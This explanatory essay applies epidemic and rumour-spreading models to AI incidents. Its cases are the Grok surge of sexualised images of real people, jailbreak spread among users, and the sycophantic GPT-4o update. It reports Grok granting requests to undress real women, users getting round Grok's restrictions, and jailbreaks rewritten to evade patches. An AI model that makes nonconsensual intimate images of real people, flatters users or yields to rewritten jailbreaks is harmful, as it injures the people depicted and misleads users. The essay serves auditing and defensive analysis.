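In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count everything Grok posted. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000, and their daily chart peaked at nearly 600,000.

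The 14-fold rise between these two totals over nine days corresponds to a growth rate of 0.29 per day, which gives a reproduction number (R0) of 3.9 if γ is 0.1. This estimate assumes that the rise was exponential and that existing users caused it. A sudden jump on December 31 for some other reason would have produced the same totals.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the sharp rise in these images to December 29, shortly after Musk announced a feature for editing any image on X with one click. Fortune (2026) reported that the problem grew rapidly when Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter other people's pictures. Either change could have increased the number of images even if no user copied another.

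The nonprofit estimated that there were 4.6 million images from December 29 to January 8. If it and the newspaper counted the same images, the difference between their totals leaves roughly 100,000 to 200,000 for December 29 and 30, or 50,000 to 100,000 a day, compared with 16,000 to 30,000 a day in the week before. So the rise probably began before Musk's posts, though they may well have accelerated it. An early rise is consistent with both imitation and the new feature.

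Imitation was possible. The Quint described replies under women's photos that asked Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Anyone who saw such a reply could check whether the request had worked and try it on another photo, much as Tensor Trust players reused attacks that had beaten them. Musk's posts fit both explanations. Other users could copy him, but he had an audience of millions, whereas the SIR equations give every infected user the same contact rate.

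A huge burst can also happen while R(t) stays below 1. Suppose a celebrity's post prompts 100,000 people to try something, and each person who tries it leads an average of 0.5 others to do the same, so R(t) is 0.5 throughout. The first 100,000 people lead to 50,000 more, who lead to 25,000 more, and so on, until the total reaches 200,000. To tell such a burst apart from an epidemic, investigators would need to know how many of the later users had seen an earlier user's request, and how many had only seen Musk's post or the new button.

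### What the restrictions did

X introduced its first restriction on January 8 or 9, depending on the source, by limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. In SIR terms, the paywall mainly removed people from the susceptible group. Suppose R(t) had been 3 and paying users were otherwise typical. The paywall would then have brought R(t) below 1 as long as fewer than a third of susceptible users paid. But the people most determined to make such images may also have been the most willing to pay.

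The second restriction followed on January 14. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also blocked Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal. This lowered the chance that a copied request would work, which is part of β. The block was incomplete at first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that on the morning of January 15 users in Britain, France and Belgium could still get Grok to produce swimwear pictures of real people.

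Users could also get around the block. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Anyone who moved there would have disappeared from the public counts while still making images, so some of the apparent recovery may have been a fall in ascertainment.

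Even with a complete daily series, it would be hard to tell how much each restriction achieved, because they came less than a week apart. Kapoor reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether on the weekend between the restrictions. Regulators in Britain and California also announced investigations that week, which may have deterred some users.

### Three per cent of what?

Some misuse continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, 2026) repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies between February 19 and March 27. They examined 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image and confirmed 1,526 (3.05%) in which a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

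It would be tempting to set this beside the figures from January and conclude that the restrictions had cut the problem from 65% to 3%. The studies measured quite different things:

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | images that sexualised women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | images that sexualised anyone | 65% |
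| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | conversations with an explicit request that Grok granted | 2.94–3.05% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. It did not look at the prompts, so its total includes pictures people made of themselves and pictures that were already sexualised. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, each of which can contain several images, and included only those where both the request and the result met their definition.

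The figures depended heavily on the definition used, even within the original surge. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in the first week of January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The nonprofit's estimate averages 11,400 an hour over 11 days, including the quieter start. In *Grok Unleashed*, an analysis for the group AI Forensics, Bouchaud used a third definition, "minimal attire", which applied to 53% of the images analysed from December 25 to January 1.

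Checking by hand also changed the result. Fontana and colleagues screened conversations with a language model, which flagged 2,643 of them (5.3%). A human reviewer rejected more than 40% of these. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been cases, the share would have been 5.8%.

The biggest obstacle is that the sample gives only a share, and the number of cases also depends on how many images Grok was making each day, which is unknown. A smaller and different group of people used the feature after the paywall, and three per cent of a small total would be a large improvement on January. Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they state that they cannot determine whether the prevalence rose, fell or stayed the same.

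Cases continued throughout the five weeks, with the daily share mostly in the low single digits and slightly above 6% on one day. This resembles the persistent level of an SIRS model, in which new infections keep replacing recoveries. But many of the cases came from the same people. Of the 839 users with a confirmed case, 170 had more than one, and they accounted for 56.2% of all cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, which is nearly one case per person per day in the sample alone. An SIR model should count each of them as one infected user with a long infectious period, not as dozens of new infections. Suspending those nine accounts might have reduced the case count by about a fifth, at least until their owners opened new ones, while leaving R(t) almost unchanged.

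Later reports do not establish the trend. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reported that Canada's privacy commissioner found the number of images had fallen but xAI still did not comply with privacy law. xAI had declined to suspend the tool until adequate safeguards were in place. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such content was still on the platform. Old images can stay online for months after people stop requesting new ones, so their presence is not evidence of a rebound. To detect a rebound, X or an outside auditor would need daily counts from before January 8 until well after January 14, using the same definition throughout.

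### A source the provider can switch off

OpenAI had a simpler task with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, because it could withdraw the common source of exposure. Once the rollback was complete, about five days after the release began, no new conversation could expose anyone to that version. This did not depend on how many users were still susceptible or already affected, so no threshold was involved.

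A rebound caused by a faulty model would also look different from the one in the jailbreak example. Suppose the model affects one in 1,000 susceptible users per day, and the service has 1,000,000 susceptible users. If the provider removes the model and later restores it by mistake, about 1,000 new cases occur on the first day back, even if everyone affected earlier has recovered. About 1,000 more occur the next day, so the total rises in a nearly straight line. When the patch failed in the jailbreak example, the 4,100 users still infected on day 45 caused new cases at a rate of about 1,170 a day. That rate started close to the faulty model's, but it grew by about a fifth every day, and it would have been zero if no infected users had remained.

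OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, brought it back only for paying users who chose it, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The model restored in August was one that Lopez had linked to most of the persona cases she found on Reddit, but it did not contain the April update, so OpenAI was not releasing the same fault again.

Those dates are a better guide to who was exposed in ChatGPT than any contact rate. Before August 7, GPT-4o was the default for a very large number of people. After its return, it reached only paying customers who selected it. That group was much smaller, but a high proportion of it may have been users who were already attached to the model. To show how risky the returned model was for them, an audit would need to divide new cases by the number of people who chose it, because dividing by all ChatGPT users would make it look almost harmless.

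## Where does the comparison with disease fail for information and imitation?

A jailbreak that users copy from each other fits the SIR equations much better than a faulty model update does. But people don't copy a prompt or adopt a belief quite the way they catch measles, and some of the differences change how an outbreak grows and ends.

### Stopping because everyone already knows

In the SIR model, infected people recover at a constant rate γ, whatever anyone else does. But someone who posts a jailbreak on a forum might stop once other users reply that everybody has seen it. In *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor*, Rada, Coletti and colleagues (2020) trace this idea to a model that Daley and Kendall proposed in the 1960s. It divides people into ignorants, who have not heard a rumour; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it.

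An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. When two spreaders meet, both lose interest and become stiflers, and a spreader who meets a stifler also becomes one. Maki and Thompson later simplified the model so that only the person who starts the conversation stops. In a large population, both versions lead to the same equations. Let x be the share of ignorants and y the share of spreaders, and suppose each spreader contacts one random person per unit of time. A share x of these contacts creates a new spreader, and the remaining 1 − x turn the spreader into a stifler:

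dx/dt = −x × y

dy/dt = x × y − (1 − x) × y = (2x − 1) × y

Suppose spreaders win over ignorants at a rate λ and lose interest at a rate α when they contact someone who already knows the rumour. Then dy/dt is (λx − α(1 − x)) × y. At the start almost nobody knows the rumour, so x is almost 1 and dy/dt is about λ × y. The number of spreaders therefore grows even if the rumour is very unconvincing. This means the basic model has no threshold, unlike an SIR model, in which the first patient may recover before infecting anyone.

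The share of people who never hear the rumour can be found by dividing the second equation by the first, which gives dy/dx = −2 + 1/x. Since x starts at 1 and y at 0, the solution is y = 2 − 2x + ln x. The rumour ends when y returns to 0, at x = 0.203, so about 20% of people never hear it. The share of spreaders peaks when x is one half, at 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak in the random versions of both models approaches this value as the population grows.

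No single SIR outbreak can match a rumour that peaks at about 30% of people and never reaches about 20%. With an R0 of 2, about 20% of people are never infected, but the peak is only 15%. With an R0 of 3, the peak is 30%, but only 6% are never infected. An auditor who fitted an SIR model to such a rumour would therefore get an R0 of about 3 from the peak and 2 from the final count.

Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, combined the two models by letting spreaders also forget the rumour, or tire of it, at a rate δ. This restores the SIR threshold, because forgetting happens even when nobody else knows the rumour. If λ and α are daily rates that already include the number of contacts, the rumour takes off only if λ is greater than δ. The share z who eventually hear it satisfies the same equation as the final size of an SIR outbreak,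 with a different number in place of R0:

z = 1 − e^(−εz), where ε = (λ + α) / (δ + α)

Suppose two jailbreaks both have a λ of 0.3 and a δ of 0.1, so both initially grow at 0.2 per day. If spreaders of the first never stop for social reasons (α = 0), it eventually reaches 94% of susceptible users. If the second has an α of 0.3, it reaches only 58%. Their early case counts would be almost identical, so an auditor would learn little about α until the outbreak was well under way. Forum records could help by showing whether people stop posting a prompt after someone replies that it is old.

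In the model without forgetting, a partial fix would shrink the outbreak but not prevent it. If the spreading rate λ equals the stifling rate α, the rumour reaches 80% of people, and if the provider cuts λ to a tenth of α, it still reaches 18%. Real users lose interest on their own, so the version with forgetting, which has a threshold, seems more realistic for jailbreaks. A stifler has only stopped sharing and may still be using the jailbreak, so an auditor should not count that person as recovered.

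The figure of 20% also depends on how easily people give up. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* found that this share (2020) falls exponentially with the number of failed attempts a spreader makes before losing interest. Rada and colleagues changed a different rule, so that people had to hear the rumour several times before they spread it:

| Hearings needed | Never hear it | Hear it but never spread it | Spread it |
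|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| 3 | 7% | 43% | 50% |

More people hear the rumour when it is harder to believe, because listeners who are not yet convinced do not discourage the spreaders, who carry on for longer. In an audit, exposure to harmful AI behaviour could likewise rise while infections fell.

### Waiting for a second source

One persistent friend could supply all the hearings that Rada and colleagues require. But Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that people often need encouragement from different sources before they adopt costly, risky or controversial behaviour. They called such behaviour a complex contagion. A disease can spread from a single carrier, even if it takes many contacts. If each contact has a 3% chance of transmitting the disease, ten contacts with the same carrier have a 26% chance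 overall. If a behaviour strictly required two sources, ten invitations from one friend would not spread it.

Centola and Macy gave several reasons why people wait for others before adopting a behaviour or belief. Joining a strike is less risky when many others have joined. A strange story is more credible when different people tell it, and a new fashion seems more legitimate once friends have adopted it. Emotions can also build up in a crowd. Credibility seems the most relevant reason for AI. A user whose chatbot claims to be conscious might doubt it until other users report the same. A jailbreak is easier to check, since anyone can try it in a minute, so one source may be enough. The Tensor Trust players mostly copied attacks that they had seen succeed.

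The SIR equations assume that, for a given number of susceptible people, doubling the number of infected people doubles the number of new cases. This fails if people adopt a behaviour only after encountering it from two sources. Suppose everyone has ten randomly chosen acquaintances. If 1% of the population is infected, about 9.6% of people know at least one infected person, but only 0.4% know two or more. If 10% is infected, the figures are 65% and 26%. Ten times as many infected people therefore produce about 62 times as many people with two or more sources. A single infected user would infect nobody, so R0 would be zero, yet the behaviour could still spread widely if enough people started at once.

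It could also start spreading inside a close-knit group, where one person's friends know each other. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested this with 1,528 people who joined an online health community. He randomly placed each person in one of two kinds of network and assigned them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". People had just as many buddies in both kinds, but a person's buddies were often connected to each other in the clustered networks and rarely in the random ones.

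In each network, one starting point sent invitations to register for a health forum hidden from outsiders. Whenever a participant registered, all their buddies received a message. After three weeks, an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38.26% in the random networks. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If one contact were enough to make someone register, we would expect registration to spread better in the random networks, because fewer messages would go to people who had already received one.

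A second message made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Reinforcement may therefore also keep people infected for longer, although Centola did not randomly assign the number of messages. Many people registered after only one message, so a second source was not strictly necessary. Each message came from a different buddy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second message from the same buddy would have worked as well. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot can repeat itself to the same user.

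Registering for a forum is easy, and Centola expected harder changes, such as dieting, to need more reinforcement. But researchers disagree about how much clustering helps. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that links between distant groups speed up the spread of a behaviour if people occasionally adopt it without enough encouragement. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reviews evidence for complex contagion but notes that not all information spreads this way. A provider trying to limit a simple contagion would concentrate on the best-connected accounts, but for a complex one it would look for close-knit groups whose members encourage each other.

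### A contact rate that depends on the number infected

The SIR equations can allow for reinforcement if β rises with the number of infected people. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, write this as β(I). In their simplest model, I is the share of people infected, and those who recover become susceptible again:

dI/dt = β(I) × I × (1 − I) − γ × I

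This can make an outbreak much harder to end than to prevent. Suppose γ is 0.1 and β(I) is b × (1 + 8I), so the contact rate grows steadily as more people join in. From very few cases, the behaviour spreads only if b is above 0.1. If b is 0.11, it settles at 89% of the population. If the provider then cuts b to 0.06, which would have prevented the outbreak, the infected share falls only to 77%. To end the outbreak by changing b alone, the provider would have to cut it below about 0.04.

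The numbers are invented, but *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) also found that growth and decline can follow different paths when people respond to something's overall popularity. A public view counter or a list of trending prompts might have this effect.

However, a rising β(I) does not prove that users encourage each other. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also modelled two contagions that each needed only one contact to spread but helped each other spread, as influenza and pneumococcal bacteria can. When they counted cases of only one, they got exactly the same curve as from social reinforcement. So in a randomly mixing population, even perfect case counts for one contagion cannot show whether social reinforcement or a second contagion caused the rise.

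Suppose a role-play jailbreak works better for people who also know a trick for disguising forbidden words. As the trick spreads, the jailbreak spreads faster, and its case curve steepens just as it would if users were encouraging each other. A provider that mistook the effect of the trick for encouragement might try to break up the users' forums, when patching the trick would work better.

Knowing who is connected to whom only partly helps to tell these kinds of contagion apart. In simulated networks of 10,000 people, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues could distinguish simple contagions from social reinforcement and interacting contagions by looking at how many infected neighbours people had, but they could not tell the last two from each other. They concluded that measuring reinforcement in a real social system is practically impossible because too many other ideas are spreading at the same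 time. A controlled experiment can avoid much of this problem, as Centola's did by using a forum that nobody else knew about.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues still recommend β(I) as a summary of the spread, whatever mechanism drives it. β(I) must take the same value whenever the same number of people are infected, so it cannot fit every curve, unlike a β(t) that can change freely every day. That restriction becomes a problem when the provider releases a patch, because β then changes even though the number of infected users has not. The auditor would need separate functions for the periods before and after the patch, with less data to fit each.

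### One post with thousands of readers

Many people may also copy a jailbreak from the same popular post. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied about a billion cases in which someone introduced a news story, video, image or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. For each case, they used the later reposts to reconstruct a tree showing who had passed the item to whom.

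They measured the shape of each tree by its structural virality, the average number of steps between two people in it. If 100 people repost an item directly from one person, most pairs are two steps apart, and the average is 1.98. If the same 101 people pass it along in a single chain, the average is 34. The average stays close to 2 however large a broadcast becomes, but it rises as an item spreads from person to person through more generations.

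Structural virality was typically low, even for the most popular items, so popularity depended mainly on the size of the largest broadcast. But items of the same size varied greatly in how they had spread, and some had passed through many generations. The total number of reposts was therefore a poor guide to how an item had spread. The shape of the growth curve is also weak evidence, because advertising and mass media can produce the same S-shaped curve that researchers often take as a sign of contagion.

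These results are a problem for a model that gives every infected person the same contact rate. Goel and colleagues simulated a network of 25 million people whose number of neighbours ranged from tens to tens of millions. A simple contagion with a low infection rate then reproduced many features of the Twitter data, but not the full variety of tree shapes. To use this version of the model, an auditor would need to know the audience of each account, and could still learn little about the rare large outbreaks from an average reproduction number. More than 99% of items stopped within one generation, and only about one in a million became what the paper calls a viral hit.

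The data describe how people shared links on Twitter more than a decade ago, and reposting a link takes less effort than using a jailbreak. An auditor could still calculate structural virality for a jailbreak if forum records showed where people had found it. If the value were near 2, it would probably make sense to remove the few posts with the most readers. But the records would not include private messages, so one long chain could look like several unrelated broadcasts.

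### Users who go looking for it

Unlike measles, jailbreaks are something people search for, and a single pinned post can supply everyone who wants one. The number of new cases then depends on how many people are susceptible (S) but not on how many are already infected (I), as with a faulty model update. An auditor could add a separate term for people who find the post by searching, but would need data held by the forum or search engine to estimate it.

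People also judge what they find. *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process* (Brooks and Porter, 2024) places every person and piece of content on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. In its model, people pass content on only if it is close enough to their own opinion. Suppose opinions are spread evenly, people accept content within 0.1 of their own view, and each spreader reaches eight new people. Content at 0.5 appeals to 20% of people and has a reproduction number of 1.6. Extreme content at 0 appeals to only 10%, so its reproduction number is 0.8 and it dies out. The reproduction number depends on the audience as well as the content, so an auditor cannot assume that a figure from one community will hold in another. The example also assumes that people are connected at random, while in reality those with similar opinions tend to be connected.

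Some people who recognise a harmful message may object to it as well as refuse to share it. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) compares these two reactions. Suppose each spreader approaches four people in turn, and half of all people would pass the message on. If the others ignore it, each spreader creates two new spreaders on average, and the message can spread widely. If they object instead, and the first objection persuades the spreader to stop, the average is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.94, and the message dies out. The result assumes that every objection works, which seems optimistic for a forum where people go to find jailbreak prompts.

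### Prompts that change as people copy them

Brooks and Porter assume that nobody alters the content, although they point out that content on real social media changes constantly. Users have a good reason to alter a jailbreak when a patch stops it from working. A virus mutates at random, but a person can rewrite a prompt specifically to get around the patch, so patching a jailbreak may lead to a new version of it.

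Counting all versions together can then make a successful patch look like a failure. Suppose 20,000 people use a jailbreak when a patch cuts its β from 0.3 to 0.05, and 20 others use a rewritten version whose β is still 0.3. If γ is 0.1 and nearly everyone is still susceptible, use of the old version shrinks at a rate of 0.05 per day while use of the new one grows at 0.2. Total cases fall for about 22 days, to roughly 8,300, and then rise. Over that time, a single estimate of β would climb from 0.05 to 0.1, which would suggest that the patch was wearing off even though its effect on the old version hadn't changed.

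Epidemiologists handle such cases by giving each strain its own infected group and contact rate, and by including how much immunity to one strain protects against another. If every user can be susceptible, infected or recovered for each version separately, two versions give nine possible combinations and ten give 59,049. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) describes this exponential growth as a general problem for models of interacting contagions. Grouping all versions that the same patch stops would keep the model smaller, and regular tests of the patch would identify which versions to group.

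### The dispute over the metaphor

Some researchers object to describing information as an infection. In February 2020, the World Health Organization called the flood of true and false information about COVID-19 an "infodemic". Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, criticise the term for three reasons. An epidemic has a well-defined, traceable cause, while information comes from many independent sources with different aims. People also choose what to read, believe and share, so information does not simply infect them. Finally, much information spreads by broadcast instead of gradually from person to person.

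The objection about causes is weaker for a copied jailbreak, because an auditor can often trace the text, than for manipulation, where similar beliefs may arise independently. The point about choice does not rule out using a contact rate, but it limits what the model can predict, as with the persona seeds on Reddit. The evidence from Twitter supports the point about broadcasts.

The metaphor may also encourage bad policy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Are we really living in an infodemic* argues that the language of epidemiology can distract from the real causes of problems such as vaccine misinformation, and lead to ineffective policies or even human rights violations. For example, an AI provider that thought of misled users as carriers might close their accounts instead of helping them.

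Simon and Camargo accept that epidemic models can help researchers understand how information spreads, but deny that this makes information behave like a virus. Brooks and Porter acknowledge the dispute but consider the parallels worth exploring, because content, like disease, sometimes spreads very far and sometimes soon dies out. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor can use the equations to work out what would follow if users copied each other at a certain rate, without treating a good fit to the data as evidence that users did copy each other.

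Other researchers have tried to include people's judgement in the equations. Sampson and Restrepo (2025), in *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity*, model two rival beliefs in a population whose average opinion, A, ranges from −1 to 1. People accept a belief more readily and give it up more slowly if it matches their opinion. The reproduction number of the belief at +1 is

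R = r0 × (1 + A + ε) / (1 − A + ε)

where r0 is its value in a neutral population, and a smaller ε means a stronger bias. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the rumour model.) With an r0 of 0.8 and an ε of 1.5, the belief dies out in a neutral population. If A is 0.5, R is 1.2 and the belief spreads.

In Sampson and Restrepo's model, hearing a belief also moves people's opinions towards it, even when they do not adopt it. In some simulations, both beliefs lost supporters at first, but one later recovered and took over. Sampson and Restrepo did not test the model on real people, but if users respond similarly, an exposure that causes no infection could make later exposures more likely to cause one. An auditor who recorded only infections would miss this effect.

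Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, compared a model with human behaviour. Their simulated people have an optimistic bias, respond to repeated messages from different sources, and may keep quiet when most of their neighbours seem to disagree. In the online experiments, participants in small networks sent each other "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. The model's curves did not differ significantly from the participants', except in the smallest networks, which had ten people each. This agreement is encouraging, but it is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance, because the researchers also used online experiments to estimate the model's behavioural parameters.

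Krishna and colleagues then used the model to test who should receive a correct warning first. In sparse networks, 43% of simulated people ended up with the correct belief when the first recipients were chosen at random, compared with 31% when the first recipients tended to keep quiet and 51% when they were outspoken. In dense networks, the figures were 38%, 24% and 53%. A plain SIR model could not have produced this result because it doesn't represent people who know something but are afraid to say it. But Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce similar curves. A provider would do well to try this approach with a small group before relying on outspoken users to warn others about a faulty chatbot.

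## Can an auditor tell spread between users from exposure to the same model?

Rumour models and SIR models both assume that people pass something to each other. If an auditor fits the SIR equations to cases that all came from a common source, such as a faulty AI model, the reproduction number, trend and forecast can all be badly wrong.

### An epidemic without transmission

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and a fault in its model leads 1,000 of them a day to adopt a false belief. Nobody infects anybody else, and the recovery rate γ is 0.1. The infected group gains 1,000 people a day and loses a tenth of its members:

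dI/dt = 1,000 − 0.1 × I

If nobody is infected at the start, the solution is

I = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

The number of infected users levels off at 10,000, when recoveries also reach 1,000 a day. An auditor who assumes that every new case came from an existing one will calculate R(t) as new cases divided by recoveries, or 1,000 / (0.1 × I). This gives

R(t) = 1 / (1 − e^(−0.1t))

| Day | New cases per day | Infected users | R(t) from the SIR fit |
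|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 952 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,935 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6,321 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 9,502 | 1.05 |

The auditor would report that a very contagious behaviour had almost been brought under control within a month, even though the fault was doing as much damage on day 30 as on day 1. If the provider had posted a warning on its help page in the first week, the warning would seem to have worked. The forecasts would be even further off. An SIR outbreak with an R0 of 2.5, the value on day 5, eventually reaches about 90% of the population, or 90 million people. The fault would affect 365,000 people in a year at 1,000 a day.

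Providers often release a new model to a small share of users first, and this can make the case counts look more like an epidemic. If the number of users with the faulty version doubles every day, so does the number of new cases. R(t) then settles at about 7.9 and stays there until the doubling stops, which resembles the steady early growth of a real outbreak.

Withdrawing the model gives the auditor useful evidence. New cases stop at once, and R(t) drops from 1.05 to 0. If users had been infecting each other, the 9,500 still infected on day 30 would have kept causing new cases. But the auditor gets this evidence only after the provider has acted, and long reporting delays can hide it.

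### Adding an outside source

The SIR equations can include exposure to a faulty model if they have a term for it:

dI/dt = (a + β × I/N) × S − γ × I

Here a is the share of susceptible users whom the outside source infects each day. In the example, a is 0.00001 and β is zero. When nobody is infected, the equation reduces to dI/dt = a × S, which is positive as long as anyone is susceptible. Cases would therefore reappear even if every infected user recovered overnight. No reduction in β could prevent this, so the threshold of 1 no longer determines whether the behaviour can persist.

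If recovered users become susceptible again and β is below γ, the infected group settles at about a × N / (γ − β), as long as it stays a small share of the population. With no transmission that is 10,000 users, as before. With a β of 0.05 it is 20,000, because each user infected by the model leads to an average of one more infection, either directly or through other users. In that case, stopping all transmission between users would halve the infected group, while removing the faulty model would eventually clear it.

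To estimate both rates, an auditor can plot each day's new cases per susceptible user against the infected share, I/N. The points should fall on a straight line that starts at a and has a slope of β. In the first example the line is flat, so the auditor would correctly find no transmission. In the gradual release, new cases rise in proportion to the infected group, so the line starts at zero and has a slope of 0.79. The auditor would wrongly conclude that users caused every case. The method works only if a is constant or the auditor knows how it changed. In the gradual release, the auditor would find a constant risk by dividing each day's new cases by the number of people using the faulty version.

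Economists have long used a similar equation for new products. In Frank Bass's 1969 model, some people buy a product because of outside influences such as advertising, and others because people around them have bought it. This is the equation above with γ set to zero, so nobody gives the product up and everyone eventually adopts it. In *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (2010), Hill, Rand and colleagues objected that people can acquire and lose many behaviours repeatedly. Their SISa model keeps the outside source, which they call "automatic" infection, and returns people who recover to the susceptible group.

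They applied it to obesity in the Framingham Heart Study, which has examined residents of a Massachusetts town every few years and recorded their friends, relatives and coworkers. People who were not obese had about a 1.9% chance per year of becoming obese, plus 0.5 percentage points for each obese contact. Obese people had about a 4% chance per year of recovering, regardless of how many non-obese contacts they had. The reproduction number was about 0.35, so obesity would have died out if it had depended on transmission alone.

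The model predicted that obesity would level off at 42% of the population (plausible range 25% to 54%). Removing all transmission lowered the prediction by about seven points, while halving the automatic rate lowered it by about 15 points. For a provider in a similar position, fixing the AI model would reduce harm far more than breaking up user forums. *Emotions as infectious diseases in a large social network* (2010), by the same researchers, reported that contentment and discontent also spread this way.

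All these estimates assume that people with more obese contacts became obese more often because of those contacts. Two studies, one of doctors and one of Yahoo users, show how much of an apparent contagion can have other causes.

### The doctors who seemed to copy each other

In the 1950s, the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities came to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their book became a standard example of social contagion. But Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) pointed out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that it had left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had budgeted for about two mailings a week to every physician in the United States.

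Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors over 17 months. They measured contagion in four ways, based on which colleagues each doctor talked to or resembled in social position. Without advertising in the model, all four measures were significant, and a doctor with the greatest possible exposure had two to three times the odds of adopting the drug. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines to the model, giving older advertisements less weight. None of the four contagion effects remained significant, but Lederle's advertising had an effect in every version.

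The share of doctors who had adopted the drug had risen almost in step with Lederle's advertising, so a model that left out the advertising attributed its effect to the influence of colleagues. An auditor who left out the growing number of people using a faulty model would likewise mistake exposure to that model for spread between users. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of pedestrians who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, which an observer might mistake for copying.

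The reanalysis doesn't rule out influence from colleagues. Its advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it could also have picked up anything else that increased over that period. It was also so closely correlated with the contagion measures that a modest contagion effect could have gone undetected. When doctors named their last source of information before adopting, colleagues were the most common answer, at 28%. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), which Van den Bulte later co-wrote, found contagion in the adoption of another new drug after controlling for marketing. Contagion and a common source can both drive adoption, and their shares can differ between products.

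### Friends who would have adopted anyway

Similarity between friends, like outside advertising, can look like contagion. Researchers call the tendency of similar people to be connected homophily. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured its effect on the adoption of a new mobile service in 2007 among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger.

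At first, the evidence pointed to contagion. The share of a user's contacts who had adopted the service was five times as high for adopters as for other users. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users with none.

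They then replaced the random comparison with a matched one. From 46 characteristics, including age, location, type of phone and the pages people read, they estimated how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted. They paired each user who had such a friend with a user who was about equally likely to have one but didn't. Users with an adopter friend were now only about three times as likely to adopt as their matches. Homophily explained more than half of the adoptions among people with adopter friends, and influence could explain at most 49.8%. This is an upper limit because friends may have been alike in ways that the 46 characteristics did not capture.

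The random comparison exaggerated influence most in the early weeks, because the first adopters were especially similar to each other. An auditor would probably face the same problem with a new jailbreak, when the provider most needs a reliable estimate of β. In the random comparison, each additional adopter friend also appeared to have more influence than the last. With matching, the effect of each additional friend stayed constant or declined, so homophily can also make it look as if users need exposure from several sources.

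Facebook checked this kind of adjustment against an experiment. For a small random sample of user-link pairs, it hid posts in which the user's friends shared the link. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used the results to measure how much more often people shared a link because they had seen a friend share it. A simple comparison that didn't use the experiment overstated this effect by 320%. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours raised this to over 97%.

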